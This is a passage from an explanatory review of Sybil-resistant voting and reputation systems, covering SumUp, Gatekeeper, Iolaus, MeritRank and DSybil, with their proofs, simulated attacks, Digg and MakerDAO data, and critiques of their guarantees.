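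Suppose 1,000 honest people vote, there is no attacker, and SumUp loses votes only when it runs out of capacity. With 100, 200, 400 and 800 tickets, SumUp collects more than half as many votes as there are tickets, so it doubles the number of tickets each time. With 1,600 tickets it collects all 1,000 votes, which is still more than half, so it doubles again. With 3,200 tickets it collects the same 1,000 votes, which is now less than half, so it stops. It ends up with about three times as many tickets as voters. In a network of a million accounts, the envelope covers only 0.3% of them.

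An attacker can try to make SumUp keep doubling the number of tickets by casting more votes. But only votes that reach the collector count towards the threshold, and in the average case 100 attack edges let through only about 100 votes. These can cause another doubling if the honest votes fall just short of a threshold. With 780 honest voters, for instance, SumUp would normally stop at 1,600 tickets, but 100 extra votes would raise the number to 3,200. Adding another 10,000 Sybils wouldn't raise it further.

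Tran and colleagues calculate that the final Cmax is at most (2/ρ) × (v + e), where v is the number of honest voters and e is the number of attack edges. The factor of 2 is included because the last doubling of Cmax can overshoot. With ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 honest voters, the limit is 4,000 tickets without an attacker and 4,400 with 100 attack edges. The derivation drops a term of size (log n)/n, but by their own inequality that term should be e times as large. Dropping the larger term makes no practical difference with 100 attack edges in a network of a million, but it would with 20,000 attack edges.

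SumUp could also stop too soon and miss most of the honest votes. *Combating Sybil attacks in cooperative systems* (Tran, 2012), a doctoral thesis, adds a proof that this won't happen if ρ is less than the share of honest votes guaranteed by the second theorem. With the default ρ of 0.5, the guaranteed share has to exceed 50%, which requires at least about 15 links per account by the Alon–Boppana bound. The proof therefore doesn't cover the default setting in sparser networks, although SumUp may still work well there because it usually collects more votes than the theorem guarantees.

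The site can't fix this by lowering ρ. Suppose an attack edge is so close to the collector that the attacker can always fill a quarter of the places. If ρ were 0.2, SumUp would collect more than ρ × Cmax votes no matter how large Cmax became, and the doubling would never stop. Tran and colleagues chose 0.5 because no way of counting votes can help a collector when the attacker controls most of its direct links. With ρ at 0.5, the doubling stops as long as the attacker's share of the places is below half.

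### An average over collectors, one object at a time

Stopping the doubling doesn't protect a collector that is next to an attack edge. Suppose one of the collector's four links goes to the attacker, and 1,000 honest people vote. SumUp stops at 6,400 tickets. A quarter of them are on the attack edge, so the attacker gets 1,600 votes and wins. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and penalize such links after negative feedback, which reduces their capacity.

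How rare this is depends on how the site uses SumUp. If every user is their own collector, the theorem's average is taken over users, so most people see totals close to the limit while a few see heavily distorted ones. If the whole site uses a single collector, a distorted total affects everyone. A single collector also makes it harder to defend the assumption that attack edges are random. An attacker who knows or can guess which account is the collector gains far more by befriending that person or their friends than by befriending strangers, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

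Tran's thesis also describes Gatekeeper, a system that depends less on a single position in the network. It distributes tickets from 100 accounts chosen by random walks, and accepts an account only if tickets from at least 20 of them reach it. A few of these starting points can be close to an attack edge, or even be Sybils, without ruining the result. The holder of the account that makes the decision must still choose its links carefully. By Tran's calculation, the account needs more than nine links if one leads to an attacker. Gatekeeper decides which accounts to accept rather than which votes to count, and its limit of O(log e) Sybils per attack edge is looser than SumUp's. Yu notes that it also requires a network in which nearly all honest accounts are about equally easy to reach, and that there was no theoretical evidence that social networks are like this.

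SumUp's limit also applies to each object separately. An attacker with 100 attack edges can therefore get about 100 votes counted on each article, or about 100,000 votes across 1,000 articles.

A hundred votes from an attacker would hardly affect an article with 4,000 honest votes, but they would outnumber a new restaurant's 30 honest ratings by more than three to one. SumUp's guarantee holds in both cases, because it limits how many of the attacker's votes count, not what share of the total they make up. An attacker who uses those votes on obscure objects can decide the result on each one, and in SumUp's design only negative feedback from the collector reduces what the attacker can do next time.

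## How well did SumUp work in tests, and where does it fail?

Tran and colleagues tested SumUp in simulations on three networks and then on nearly four years of votes from Digg. In the simulations, SumUp stayed close to its theoretical limit of one counted vote per attack edge. The Digg results are harder to interpret because nobody knew which votes were fake.

### Simulated attacks on three networks

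Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on three networks. Two came from real sites, YouTube with 446,000 accounts and the photo-sharing site Flickr with 1.5 million, and the third was an artificial network of 3 million accounts. They added ten attacker accounts to each network and gave each attacker account links from ten random honest users, making 100 attack edges. They then picked a collector and a group of honest voters at random, and let the attacker cast as many votes as would get through. Each result is an average of five runs.

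SumUp counted about one of the attacker's votes per attack edge, even when 10% of honest users voted. It counted over 90% of the honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted, and over 80% when 10% did. On the YouTube network, SybilLimit let through about 30 votes per attack edge, so an attacker with 100 attack edges would have had about 3,000 votes instead of 100. When everybody votes, the two systems have the same theoretical limit, but SumUp still let through far fewer fake votes in the tests. One reason is that many of the links into the attacker's accounts came from accounts that were no closer to the collector than the attacker's accounts were, and SumUp gives such links no tickets.

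In one respect, these results are better than the theory guarantees. If 1% of the YouTube network, or about 4,460 people, voted honestly, SumUp's doubling rule would stop at 12,800 tickets. For 100 attack edges, the theorem's upper bound on the probability that at least one falls inside the envelope would then be 2.9, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The tests still averaged about one vote per attack edge.

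But the simulations share the theory's main assumption, that attack edges are in random places, so they don't show what happens when an attacker chooses whom to befriend.

SumUp's greedy search took about 5 milliseconds to collect 1,000 votes on the YouTube network, while a standard maximum-flow method took 50 seconds. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013), a survey, objects that SumUp needs too much computing because standard maximum-flow methods are slow. That objection doesn't apply to SumUp as Tran and colleagues built it, because their version uses the greedy search. The search still collected over 80% of honest votes with the default limit of 20 detours, and over 40% with no detours.

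### When the attacker is one of the collector's friends

Tran and colleagues also simulated an unlucky collector with an attack edge as one of its four links. In this simulation, 400 honest people vote on each object, and the attacker gets a quarter of the tickets. With 1,600 tickets, SumUp counts 400 honest votes and 400 of the attacker's, a total of exactly half the number of tickets. One more vote through any of the attacker's other links makes SumUp double the tickets to 3,200. The attacker then outvotes the honest people 800 to 400.

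A larger honest turnout wouldn't help, because the number of tickets grows with it. An attacker with a quarter of the tickets gets between one and two votes for every honest vote, whether 400 or 4,000 people vote.

When the collector marks a vote as bogus, SumUp adds a penalty to every link on the path that the vote took. Penalizing only the voter wouldn't stop an attacker, who can easily replace a Sybil account. If the voter is a Sybil, the path must include an attack edge, so that edge is always penalized.

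The penalty for each bogus vote is 1/c, where c is the link's capacity. A link that can carry 800 votes is penalized 1/800 of a point, while a link that can carry one vote is penalized a full point. Without this adjustment, honest links near the collector would quickly build up large penalties, because they carry so many votes that a few are bound to be bogus.

A link with a penalty of p has a weight of 0.2^p, and each account hands out tickets in proportion to these weights. Because the weight is exponential in p, adding the same penalty to two links doesn't change the ratio between their shares.

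In the simulation, the attacker's 800 votes added one point to the penalty on the link next to the collector, which lowered that link's weight from 1 to 0.2. If the collector's other three links had no penalties, the attacker's share of the tickets would fall from 25% to 0.2/3.2, or about 6%. The doubling would also stop sooner, because the attacker could no longer inflate the count as much. After one round of feedback, the attacker could get only 97 votes counted.

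Every link keeps a capacity of at least one, so changing the weights can't reduce the attacker to less than one vote per attack edge. SumUp therefore removes any link whose penalty exceeds five. An attack edge with a capacity of one is removed after six marked votes. In the simulation, SumUp had removed 90% of the attack edges after 12 rounds and all of them after about 22, which left the attacker with no votes.

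Honest people can also lose links if somebody further along the path cheats. When SumUp removes a link, it puts back one it pruned earlier, if there is one, and it slowly restores the removed links. The attacker's votes therefore don't stay at zero. SumUp still counted over 80% of honest votes throughout the simulation.

SumUp gives no credit for good votes, so an attacker can't easily gain influence by voting honestly on things they don't care about. But its penalties work only if the collector can recognize bogus votes. Tran and colleagues give the examples of a corrupted file and a virus, which are easy to confirm. A fake five-star rating for a mediocre restaurant is much harder to identify, because some customers may have liked the food. If each user is their own collector, they can mark votes as bogus according to taste, but then SumUp will also gradually cut off honest people who disagree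 with them.

Even a collector who recognizes every bogus vote can respond only after the first attack. In the simulation, the attacker won by 800 votes to 400 before SumUp imposed any penalty, which would be enough for someone who needed to win only once.

### Nearly four years of votes on Digg

To study Digg, Tran and colleagues collected the votes on 6.5 million articles submitted between December 2004 and September 2008, and the network of follows among 3 million accounts. Digg had marked 137,480 of the articles as popular and shown them on its front page, which had several million views a day. Tran and colleagues chose Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector and ran SumUp on the votes that each popular article had received before Digg promoted it.

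Their simulations suggested that SumUp should count at least 90% of the votes on an honest article, so they treated a much lower share as a sign of an attack. They set four thresholds and inspected 30 random articles below each one:

| Share of votes counted by SumUp | Articles below threshold | Advertising, phishing or obscure politics | Many new voters | Few votes after promotion | No obvious attack |
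|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 41 | 8 of 30 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Under 30% | 131 | 6 of 30 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Under 40% | 300 | 2 of 30 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Under 50% | 800 | 1 of 30 | 10 | 4 | 15 |

"Many new voters" means that over 30% of the votes came from people who had registered on the day the article was submitted. "Few votes after promotion" means fewer than 50, whereas most front-page articles received hundreds.

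Tran and colleagues conclude that at least half of the suspicious articles show strong evidence of Sybil attacks. In the slides for their talk, they describe the evidence as "subjective", which seems fairer. A third to a half of the articles in each sample showed no obvious sign of an attack. Some of these may still have had fake votes, since interviews with people who manipulated Digg suggested that they usually promoted normal or even good articles. But an honest article can also attract many new voters, for example if a popular blog links to it. Tran and colleagues don't report inspecting articles that SumUp had not flagged, so we can't tell how common these signs were on Digg in general.

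Most of the suspicious articles had low counts because unusually many of their votes came from outside the well-connected core of the network. In this core, a chain of follow links leads from any account to any other. It contained 15% of the accounts, which cast 88% of the votes. Most accounts outside it had no followers, so SumUp had no path for collecting their votes. Digg could probably have found many of the same articles by counting votes from accounts that nobody followed.

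This also means 90% was probably too much to expect for Digg. About 12% of all votes came from outside the core, and some of those must have been from honest people who read and voted without attracting followers. In their slides, Tran and colleagues treat an article as normal if SumUp counts more than 70% of its votes.

Five of the suspicious articles provide better evidence. For each, one voter was linked to about 30 other accounts that had voted for the same article, all with similar usernames and all created on the day the article was submitted. This closely resembles the attack that SumUp is designed to limit, with many accounts behind a single voter.

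Tran and colleagues also had data on negative votes for 5,794 popular articles. Articles received more negative votes after their promotion when SumUp had counted a smaller share of their positive votes. That could mean that fake votes had promoted bad articles, although a controversial article might attract both outside supporters and negative votes. Digg didn't reveal who had cast the negative votes, so Tran and colleagues tested SumUp's penalties only in simulation.

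### Iolaus and the user with many friends

*Mitigating Sybil attacks on content rating systems*, a short proposal by Molavi Kakhki, Hannak and colleagues, raises two objections to SumUp. One is that SumUp assumes there are no Sybils near the collector. This is slightly unfair, since SumUp's penalties are meant for that case, but they help only after the collector has noticed the attack.

The other objection is that SumUp rewards well-connected people for creating Sybils. Somebody with 20 friends normally gets one vote. If they open 19 more accounts and get each friend to link to a different account, they could get up to 20 votes counted. Pruning wouldn't stop them, because each account would have only one incoming link. They wouldn't need to befriend any strangers.

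Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove (2013), in *Iolaus*, proposed an alternative that gives each rating a weight instead of either counting it or throwing it away. Every link has a capacity of one. Iolaus calculates the weights in three steps:

1. For each rater, it finds as many separate paths to the collector as it can and puts a weight of one on each.
2. If several raters' paths overload a link, it scales them down in proportion until they add up to one. It starts with the least overloaded link.
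3. It adds up what is left on each rater's paths.

In one example of how Iolaus weights ratings, a collector has links to A, B and C, and A, B, D and E rate the same object. Only A uses its link to the collector, so A's weight is 1. D and E both have paths through the link from D to B, so Iolaus halves their weights on that path. The link from B to the collector then carries 1 from B and ½ each from D and E, a total of 2, so Iolaus halves all three again. B ends up with ½ and E with ¼. D has ¼ on this path and 1 on a separate path through C, for a total of 1¼.

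D therefore gets credit for having two paths without opening a second account. The order in step 2 also matters because overloaded links far from the collector usually carry fewer paths. As a result, Sybils behind an attack edge normally have to share its single unit before they compete with honest raters.

An attacker can still gain a little influence by creating Sybils. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues show that a fully Sybilproof weighting would have to ignore every rater with more than one separate path to the collector, which in practice is almost everybody. For example, a newcomer linked to both A and B could be a second account of either one. If neither may gain from a second account, the newcomer's weight has to be zero. In an earlier proposal, they had promised that Sybils would bring no additional influence, but in Iolaus they only limit the attacker's total influence.

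Iolaus also tries to reduce the value of ratings bought from real customers, which SumUp does not address. It replaces each rating with its position among the same person's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. If somebody gives one restaurant five stars and two others two stars each, the first gets 0.83 and the others get 0.33. If somebody has rated only one restaurant, it gets 0.5 however many stars they gave it. A restaurant that buys five-star ratings from such people therefore gains much less than it would if the stars were simply averaged.

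However, an honest customer's only rating also counts as 0.5, even if the customer had food poisoning and gave one star. This could affect many people, since only 15% of users in the study's data from the local business review site Yelp had written more than five reviews. Relative ratings also do little against Sybils, which can easily leave low ratings elsewhere to make their five-star rating look exceptional, so the weights have to protect against them.

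Molavi Kakhki and colleagues compared SumUp with Iolaus on a YouTube network of 1.1 million accounts. They placed 100 attack edges at random, near the collector, or next to the best-connected users. In all three cases, the attacker had a smaller share of the total weight under Iolaus. With 100 attack edges and 100 honest voters, SumUp's limit of one vote per attack edge lets the attacker supply about half of the counted votes.

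These tests ran SumUp without its pruning, which an attacker can avoid. The paper doesn't describe giving SumUp any negative feedback, so the comparison for attackers near the collector leaves out SumUp's main defence against them.

The Iolaus paper also simulated attacks using ratings of nearly 40,000 businesses in Boston and San Francisco. In these simulations, a business near the bottom of the ranking, with ten genuine ratings, tried to climb by using fake accounts or buying ratings. With either method, it climbed much less under Iolaus than under SumUp. Buying ratings was the stronger attack because the ratings came from real people who were already well connected.

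Without an attack, Iolaus was slightly less accurate than SumUp. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues took 500 users who had each rated at least ten businesses and checked how often each system put two businesses in the same order as the user had. In Boston, Iolaus matched the user's order 70.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for both SumUp and Yelp's own filtered ratings. In San Francisco, the gap was about one percentage point. That loss of accuracy seems reasonable given the extra protection, although Iolaus's designers ran all the tests and simulated the attacks.

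### Has any platform used SumUp?

A search found no platform that has deployed SumUp, though a site could be using it without saying so, since many keep their ranking methods secret. Tran's thesis, finished three years after the original paper, still relies on the same simulations and Digg data.

The system in use that is most similar to SumUp may be the one described in *Tournesol* (2022), a public website where people compare alternatives to help decide what a recommendation algorithm should show. The site assigns voting rights by checking email domains and using its own method to pass trust from one user to another. *AgentValve* (2026) applies limits on flow to a different problem, payments between AI agents.

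Digg has had further trouble with fake accounts. Rose bought the brand in 2025 and reopened the site to the public on January 14, 2026, but it closed again two months later. Maruccia (2026) reports in *Digg relaunch fails after two months* that spammers and AI agents flooded the site. Digg banned thousands of accounts and tried standard detection tools, but these weren't enough. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said in a statement quoted by the Daily Dot that a community platform loses its foundation when people can't trust that its votes are real.

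SumUp might have limited the fake votes without Digg having to identify the bots. But a newly reopened site may have few follow links, and honest newcomers without followers would have lost their votes too. SumUp would not have reduced fake posts and comments.

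## How does MeritRank limit what fake identities can gain?

Unlike SumUp, MeritRank scores people, and a group can use the scores to set each person's pay. Nasrulin and colleagues designed it for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are blockchain-based groups with a common treasury. The attacker therefore wants to collect more money than their work deserves.

### From feedback to rewards

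MeritRank starts with a feedback graph. If Ann likes three of Ben's posts, the graph contains a link from Ann to Ben, and the link's weight is the total value of those likes. Each community decides what a like, a reply or a piece of code is worth, but no feedback can be negative.

At regular intervals, called epochs, the system calculates everyone's score from the seed and pays out rewards. Nasrulin and colleagues leave the payment rule open. For example, a DAO could pay members in proportion to their scores or give all the rewards to the top ten.

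The attacker knows how the scoring works and can set any weight on links between Sybils, but must do real work to earn each attack edge.

### Profit, cost and the constant c

Nasrulin and colleagues define the attacker's profit as the combined score of the Sybils, not counting the attacker's main account. The cost is the score that all the attacker's accounts would have without the links between them, which is the reputation they earned honestly. A system is Sybil tolerant if, as the number of Sybils grows without limit,

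profit / cost ≤ c

where c is a constant.

Suppose the members have 100 points in total, and the attacker earned five of them honestly. If c is 1.5, the Sybils can add up to 7.5 points. If rewards are proportional to scores, the attacker's share can rise from 5% to nearly 12%, and even 10,000 Sybils can't raise it further.

The attack is still profitable because it more than doubles the attacker's reward. Even a c of 0.1 could leave a profit if accounts cost a few cents each and the treasury is large. Because the limit is a multiple of the attacker's honest reputation, members with the highest reputations can gain the most from Sybils.

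The 2022 paper's definition of profit doesn't count any increase in the score of the attacker's main account, which Sybils can also raise. In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Foundations for Web3*, Nasrulin (2025) corrected this by defining the attacker's gain as the total score of all their accounts, including the main one, divided by the reputation they earned honestly. A gain of 1 means that the Sybils added nothing, and a gain of 2 means that they doubled the attacker's score. The attacker in the example has a gain of 2.5.

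### Three scores and the attacks on them

MeritRank modifies existing scoring methods, and Nasrulin and colleagues applied it to three of them. Personalized PageRank runs random walks from the seed and counts every visit to an account. Personalized hitting time counts the walks that reach the account, ignoring repeat visits within the same walk. The third method is the maximum flow between the seed and the account.

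Each method is weak against a different arrangement of Sybils:

- In a cycle attack, the main account links to a Sybil, which links back. Walks go back and forth between them, and PageRank counts every visit.
- In a serial attack, the Sybils form a chain. Hitting time gives a score to every Sybil that a walk reaches on its way down the chain.
- In a parallel attack, the main account links to many Sybils side by side, which works against plain maximum flow, as in the earlier six-account example.

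The first remedy is relative feedback, which divides the weight of each link by the total feedback its giver has given. If an attacker's account links only to one Sybil, giving that Sybil a million likes then achieves no more than giving it one. Random walks already work this way, because they follow links in proportion to their weight.

The second remedy is transitivity decay, which ends a walk at each step with probability α. Suppose α is 0.4 and 100 walks reach the attacker's main account, which links only to Sybils. On average, 60 of the walks continue. If the account has 1,000 Sybils in parallel, they have to share those 60 visits. In a chain, the first Sybil gets 60 visits, the second 36 and the third about 22. The attacker's accounts then have these total scores, including the 100 points of the main account:

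| Arrangement | PageRank | Hitting time |
|---|---|---|
| No Sybils | 100 | 100 |
| Any number of Sybils in parallel | 160 | 160 |
| One Sybil in a cycle | 250 | 160 |
| Three Sybils in a chain | 218 | 218 |
| Endless chain | 250 | 250 |

An attacker's maximum gain is therefore the same under hitting time as under PageRank, but the attacker needs a chain of Sybils to get near it under hitting time and only a single Sybil to reach it under PageRank.

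Relative feedback works less well for maximum flow. Suppose an attack edge can carry 0.1 units and the main account divides its feedback equally among ten Sybils, so each of these links can also carry 0.1. The system scores each Sybil separately, so each gets 0.1 and together they get 1, ten times what a single Sybil would get. Adding more Sybils doesn't increase this total.

### The most that a chain of Sybils can gain

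Nasrulin and colleagues don't give a formula for c, but it is easy to work one out for hitting time if every path to the Sybils goes through the attacker's main account. If that account has a score of R, the first Sybil in a chain scores at most (1 − α)R, the second (1 − α)²R, and so on. An endless chain adds up to

((1 − α)/α) × R

No other arrangement can do better than this, because a walk takes (1 − α)/α more steps on average after reaching the main account, and each step can reach at most one new Sybil.

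At α = 0.4, the Sybils can therefore gain at most 1.5 times the main account's score. An attacker needs only a few Sybils to get close to this limit, since five gain 1.38 times the score and ten gain 1.49 times.

A higher α lowers the limit, but it also makes it harder for honest people far from the seed to earn a score. At α = 0.4, only about 8% of walks last for five steps, compared with 59% at α = 0.1. Nasrulin notes that random-walk methods typically use values between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.1, the Sybils can gain up to nine times the score that the attacker earned honestly, and at 0.2, up to four times.

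### Connectivity decay and the honest newcomer

MeritRank's other main defense, connectivity decay, relies on Sybils often having only one connection to the rest of the network. If every path from the seed to an account goes through the same intermediary, MeritRank multiplies the account's score by 1 − β. With β = 0.5 the account loses half its score, and with β = 1 it loses all of it.

Checking every path would take too long in a large network, so MeritRank uses the random walks it has already run. For each account, it finds the intermediary that appears in the largest share of the walks that reached the account. If that share is at or above a threshold, it applies the penalty. With a threshold of 100%, it penalizes an account only if all of those walks went through the same intermediary.

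In the six-account example, every walk to the attacker's main account, X, goes through B, the honest user who mistakenly trusts it. MeritRank therefore penalizes X as well as the Sybils Y and Z. A and B keep their full scores because the seed links to them directly.

How much this penalty lowers the limit for a chain of Sybils depends on how the main account is connected. If several independent members have endorsed it, or the seed links to it directly, the penalty applies only to its Sybils. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the most the Sybils can gain then falls from 1.5 to 0.75 times the main account's score. If the main account has only one endorser, it loses half its score too. The attacker then ends up with fewer points, but the Sybils can still gain up to 1.5 times the main account's score.

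An honest newcomer with only one endorser looks just like X, so MeritRank halves the newcomer's score too. A single like from a second, independent endorser would restore it. With β = 1, the newcomer would have no score until that second endorsement, however much the first endorser valued their work. In the DAO that Nasrulin studied, 23% of accounts had at most one incoming link.

### A second attack edge

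An attacker can also escape connectivity decay if another honest member endorses a second account, W. The attacker can then arrange the Sybils in pairs and link each account to both members of the next pair. This gives every Sybil two separate paths to the seed, so connectivity decay no longer penalizes it. A second endorsement of X wouldn't have this effect, because the Sybils would still depend on X.

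Linking X and W to each other also frees them from the penalty. Suppose 100 walks reach these two accounts, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.5. Without links between the attacker's accounts, X and W each have one endorser, so connectivity decay leaves them with 50 points in total. With the links and enough Sybils, the attacker can get nearly 250. By the thesis's measure, that is a gain of almost 5, compared with at most 2.5 without connectivity decay. The decay therefore makes creating Sybils more worthwhile, although it doesn't raise the attacker's final score.

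The second endorsement may not be hard to get, since the attacker can do some useful work from W. A community could require three separate paths instead of two. An attacker would then need another endorsed account, but honest members with only two endorsers would also lose part of their score.

### What the theory guarantees

The ratio of profit to cost comes from Stannat and colleagues' study of networks in which participants do work for one another, such as sharing files. They call an attack strongly beneficial if this ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds Sybils, or if the attacker profits at no cost. If the ratio has a limit above 1, the attack is only weakly beneficial. They try to rule out strongly beneficial attacks, so that an attacker who wants unlimited work from others has to contribute unlimited work too.

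Seuken and Parkes published a proof in 2011 that any scoring method meeting three reasonable requirements would allow strongly beneficial attacks. Stannat and colleagues found that this proof ignored the honest work needed to create the attack edge. According to them, Seuken and Parkes agreed. But Stannat and colleagues also showed that, even after counting that work, an attacker can gain without limit if adding a Sybil never lowers the scores of the existing ones. Plain maximum flow has this weakness. Random walks avoid it because parallel Sybils have to share the same walks.

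Stannat and colleagues then give five conditions that together rule out strongly beneficial attacks on reputation:

1. An account has a positive score only if a path of feedback leads to it from the seed.
2. Parallel Sybils score no more in total than a single Sybil would.
3. The scores along an endless chain of Sybils add up to a finite total.
4. If several paths lead to an account, it scores no more than the total that separate accounts, one at the end of each path, would score.
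5. An account's score can't exceed the weakest trust along the path to it, or the sum of these amounts if there are several paths.

The proof also assumes that the second Sybil in a chain can't score more than the first would on its own. This condition seems reasonable, but it is missing from this list, and the theorem should include it.

Nasrulin and colleagues designed MeritRank's remedies to meet versions of conditions 2, 3 and 5. Neither the 2022 paper nor Nasrulin's thesis proves that they do, and hitting time violates the thesis's version of condition 2, which also covers cycles. In the example with 100 walks, a single Sybil that links back to the main account gets 60 points. With thousands of such Sybils, a walk that returns to the main account usually goes on to a new one, and their total approaches 94 points. The attacker's gain is therefore still limited, and it stays below the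 150-point limit for a chain.

An attacker can sometimes gain unlimited rewards even when its reputation is limited. Stannat and colleagues give the example of personalized PageRank, whose scores can't exceed 1. Citing earlier research, they say that an attacker with one Sybil and heavy links in both directions can still get unlimited work out of the network.

The payment rule can cause the same problem for MeritRank. Nasrulin mentions one rule that pays members in proportion to the square root of their scores, to keep top contributors from taking too much. Suppose 100 parallel Sybils share 60 points. Each has 0.6 points, with a square root of about 0.77, so together they count for about 77 when the DAO divides the treasury. The attacker's main account has 100 points, with a square root of only 10. If 10,000 Sybils share the same 60 points, they count for about 775. MeritRank has limited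 their combined score, but under this rule the attacker can take almost the whole treasury by creating enough accounts. Paying in proportion to the scores themselves avoids this.

### Simulated attacks on MakerDAO

Nasrulin and colleagues tested MeritRank with data from the forum of MakerDAO, a DAO that manages a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar. The data covered 153 weeks of posts, replies, likes and votes, from June 2019 to May 2022. They counted each like as four units of feedback. The final graph had 2,057 nodes and 35,853 edges. They added an artificial seed and linked it each week to the ten members with the highest scores.

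The attacker was chosen at random from the ten most reputable members after the first 20 weeks, and then attacked every week. The tests used up to 50 Sybils. Transitivity decay reduced the attacker's gain, and the two random-walk scores did better than maximum flow. Adding connectivity decay reduced the gain further.

The paper reports that the attacker gained nothing at β = 0.0, but this contradicts its formula, because multiplying a score by 1 − 0 leaves it unchanged. Nasrulin's thesis gives β as 1.0, which fits the formula. The 2022 charts also include results for α = 0. Nasrulin notes in the thesis that walks would never end at that value, and starts at 0.05 instead.

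The thesis reports new tests on the same data, with up to 100 Sybils. At α = 0.05, a single attack with 50 Sybils multiplied the attacker's reputation by at most 1.5 to 2.5. Attacks repeated every week gained more, especially under maximum flow. In one test, the attacker added 50 Sybils a week for the remaining 133 weeks, a total of 6,650, which is more than three times the number of accounts in the original graph. With hitting time and both decays set to 0.3, the multiplier stayed at 1.5.

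Nasrulin concludes that MeritRank is Sybil tolerant with a c between 1 and 2. This range comes from simulated attacks and isn't a guarantee. A chain of 50 Sybils at α = 0.05 could in theory raise an attacker's hitting-time score to 18.5 times its honest level, far above what the tests found. The simulated gains may have been smaller because the attacker was an established member who had given feedback to many others, so walks that reached the attacker's account could leave through those links instead of going down the chain. A real attacker could prevent this by giving the links to the Sybils enough weight.

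The choice of attacker also affects the test of connectivity decay. While the attacker is in the top ten, the seed links directly to their account, so MeritRank penalizes only the Sybils. An attacker with a single honest endorser would be a different test. Another problem is that the seed chooses its links by score. At a low α, a Sybil of a leading member could score high enough to enter the top ten, and the seed would then link to it directly.

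All these results come from attacks that the researchers simulated on one forum. They show that the decays can greatly reduce attackers' gains in a network like MakerDAO's, but not how well MeritRank would work against people who adapt to it or in a network where most members have few connections.

### What the decays cost honest members

Both decays apply to everybody, even without an attack. Nasrulin measured their side effects by running MeritRank on the MakerDAO graph without Sybils and counting how many of the original top 100 members stayed on the list. Connectivity decay changed the list least, while transitivity decay removed more members as α increased.

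At α = 1, every score fell to zero except those of the seed's direct neighbors, which rose sevenfold on average. Connectivity decay changed scores less overall because it doesn't penalize members with several independent connections. In the 2022 paper, connectivity decay also lost less information than transitivity decay.

MakerDAO's top 100 members were well placed to keep their positions because they had many connections to one another and about 60% of them were active in at least half of the weeks. Checking only this group therefore gives little information about newcomers and occasional contributors, who are more likely to lose their scores.

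### Why favoring recent feedback didn't help

An attacker could earn one endorsement and benefit from it for years. MeritRank has no negative feedback, so a member who discovers the attack can't mark the account down the way a collector can in SumUp. The member can only stop giving it feedback and give more to others, which slowly reduces its share. Nasrulin and colleagues therefore tested a third decay, called epoch decay, which gives older feedback less weight.

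Epoch decay made the attacks more profitable, and the attacker's gain grew as the decay became stronger. Nasrulin and colleagues explain that epoch decay favors new feedback, and an attacker can create new Sybils with new links every week. Honest members, whose reputation comes partly from older work, lose reputation relative to these Sybils.

In Nasrulin's later tests, which used hitting time with α = 0.05, epoch decay had a weaker effect. It made little difference to the attacker's gain, which stayed high. The earlier and later tests used different settings and measured the gain differently, so it isn't clear how much harm epoch decay does, but neither showed any benefit. Epoch decay also hurt honest members. With a decay of only 0.1, 63% of the original top 100 stayed in the top 100.

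The formula for one version of epoch decay, which reduces the weights of old links, appears to be wrong in both publications. In the thesis, a decay of 0 removes the older feedback and a decay of 1 keeps all of it, which is backwards. If the simulation used this formula, the results for that version are unreliable. The other version, which reduces old reputation scores directly, doesn't have this problem.

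### MeritRank in a file-sharing network

Nasrulin's thesis also describes a MeritRank-based system deployed in Tribler, a file-sharing program. Users' computers recorded how much data others had provided, and each computer used itself as the seed when ranking the others. Between April 2022 and April 2023, the network grew to 27,259 nodes and 204,927 edges.

The deployment shows that the method can run outside a simulation, but the thesis reports no measurements of Sybil attacks on Tribler. Its Sybil attack tests used a simulated Bitcoin network, where the attacker and their Sybils ranked on average 12% higher than they deserved. That simulation used an α of 0.2, and calculating the scores from 2,000 walks took about a tenth of a second for a network of 7,518 nodes.

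A seed may also be able to score only a small part of a real network, as happened in Tribler. Half the users had dealt with at most one other user, and the largest connected group contained only 7,382 nodes. On average, a computer could rank between 600 and 1,000 others, or about 2% to 4% of the network. The thesis describes Tribler as using transitivity decay but doesn't mention connectivity decay, which would have reduced the scores of many honest users with only one contact.

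## Can influence be limited without a trust graph?

SumUp and MeritRank both need data on who trusts or endorses whom. Many platforms have only accounts and their ratings. These platforms can still base an account's influence on how often its earlier ratings turned out to be right. But an attacker can build up good track records for many accounts at once, so platforms have to be careful about which ratings they reward.

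### Which correct votes deserve credit

The easiest way to build a good record is to vote for things that are obviously good. If 500 people have already recommended a news story, one more vote for it is correct but useless. A system that rewards every correct vote would let 1,000 Sybils vote for the same story and gain influence without helping anyone. A trial period only delays this, since each Sybil can cast the required number of correct votes and then cheat.

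Resnick and Sami's influence limiter (2007) gives the most trust to the first person who votes for a good item, and less and less to later voters. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009), in *DSybil*, object that an attacker can often tell which items will be popular and have all the Sybils vote first. They also find the assumptions behind the limiter's guarantee too restrictive, because everybody has to vote on every item in a fixed order.

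Resnick and Sami later showed that any limit of this kind discards information from honest newcomers, who look just like Sybils at first.

### How DSybil gives and withdraws trust

DSybil recommends items such as news stories or shared files to one user at a time, whom Yu and colleagues call Alice. Every other account has a trust score that applies only to Alice and starts at zero. People vote only for items they consider good, and Alice reports whether she liked the item she received. With the settings that Yu and colleagues chose, DSybil follows these rules:

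1. If an item's voters have a total trust of at least 1, DSybil can recommend that item. If several items qualify, it may pick any of them. If none does, it picks an item at random.
2. If Alice likes an item that DSybil picked at random, its voters with no trust share 0.5 points equally. DSybil then doubles the trust of everybody who voted for it.
3. If Alice likes an item that had enough trust to qualify, nobody's trust changes.
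4. If Alice dislikes an item, DSybil halves the trust of everybody who voted for it.

Under the third rule, DSybil doesn't reward anyone if an item already had enough trusted votes, because Alice didn't need more help to find it.

Suppose Eva is an honest voter who shares Alice's taste, and an attacker has four Sybils. Alice reads one story a day:

| Day | Story Alice reads | Voters | Their total trust | Eva's trust afterwards | Each Sybil's trust afterwards |
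|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Eva and the Sybils | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Good | Eva and the Sybils | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
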